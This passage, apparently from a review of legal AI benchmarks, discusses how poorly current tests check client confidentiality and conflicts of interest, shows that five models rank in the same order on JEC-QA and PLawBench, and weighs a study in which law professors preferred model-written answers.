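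Some examinations cover a lawyer's duties to a client. The Greek one includes the rules of the profession, and the NextGen examination tests ethics alongside other subjects. But a model can answer a question about confidentiality correctly and still put one client's information into another client's document. Shi and colleagues include professional norms in their grading criteria but report no separate score for them in their main results. Each of Harvey's tasks concerns a single client's matter, so they are a poor test of whether an agent would keep two clients' confidential information separate or identify a conflict of interest. Researchers could test this by giving an agent files from two clients with opposing interests and a request from one of them.

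### Evidence in the models' favour

Large differences in examination scores seem to go with large differences in practical work. Five models appear in both the JEC-QA comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues and the results of Shi and colleagues.

| Model | JEC-QA case-analysis questions (%) | PLawBench overall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 57.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 54.2 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 58.0 |
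| Qwen3-8B | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 35.8 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This supports the reply to Kapoor and colleagues, since the examination questions seem to measure an ability that also matters in practical tasks. That ability may not be specifically legal, because more capable models tend to do better on any difficult test. The agreement is less useful for choosing between models with similar scores, as the results for Ernie and GPT-5 show.

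The low scores on work tasks do not mean that lawyers would do better. The contract test and Harvey's leaderboards do not compare models directly with human experts, but a 2026 Stanford study did. Law professors compared answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred a model's answer to a colleague's 75 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that models can write legal answers that experts value.

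However, professors may prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. They may choose the clearer or more complete of two sound answers, or miss an invented case in a well-organised one. Counting the legal errors in both sets of answers would help separate writing quality from accuracy. The comparison also covers only finished answers. A model whose answers were always preferred could still be worse than the same professors at discovering that a client has left out a decisive fact.
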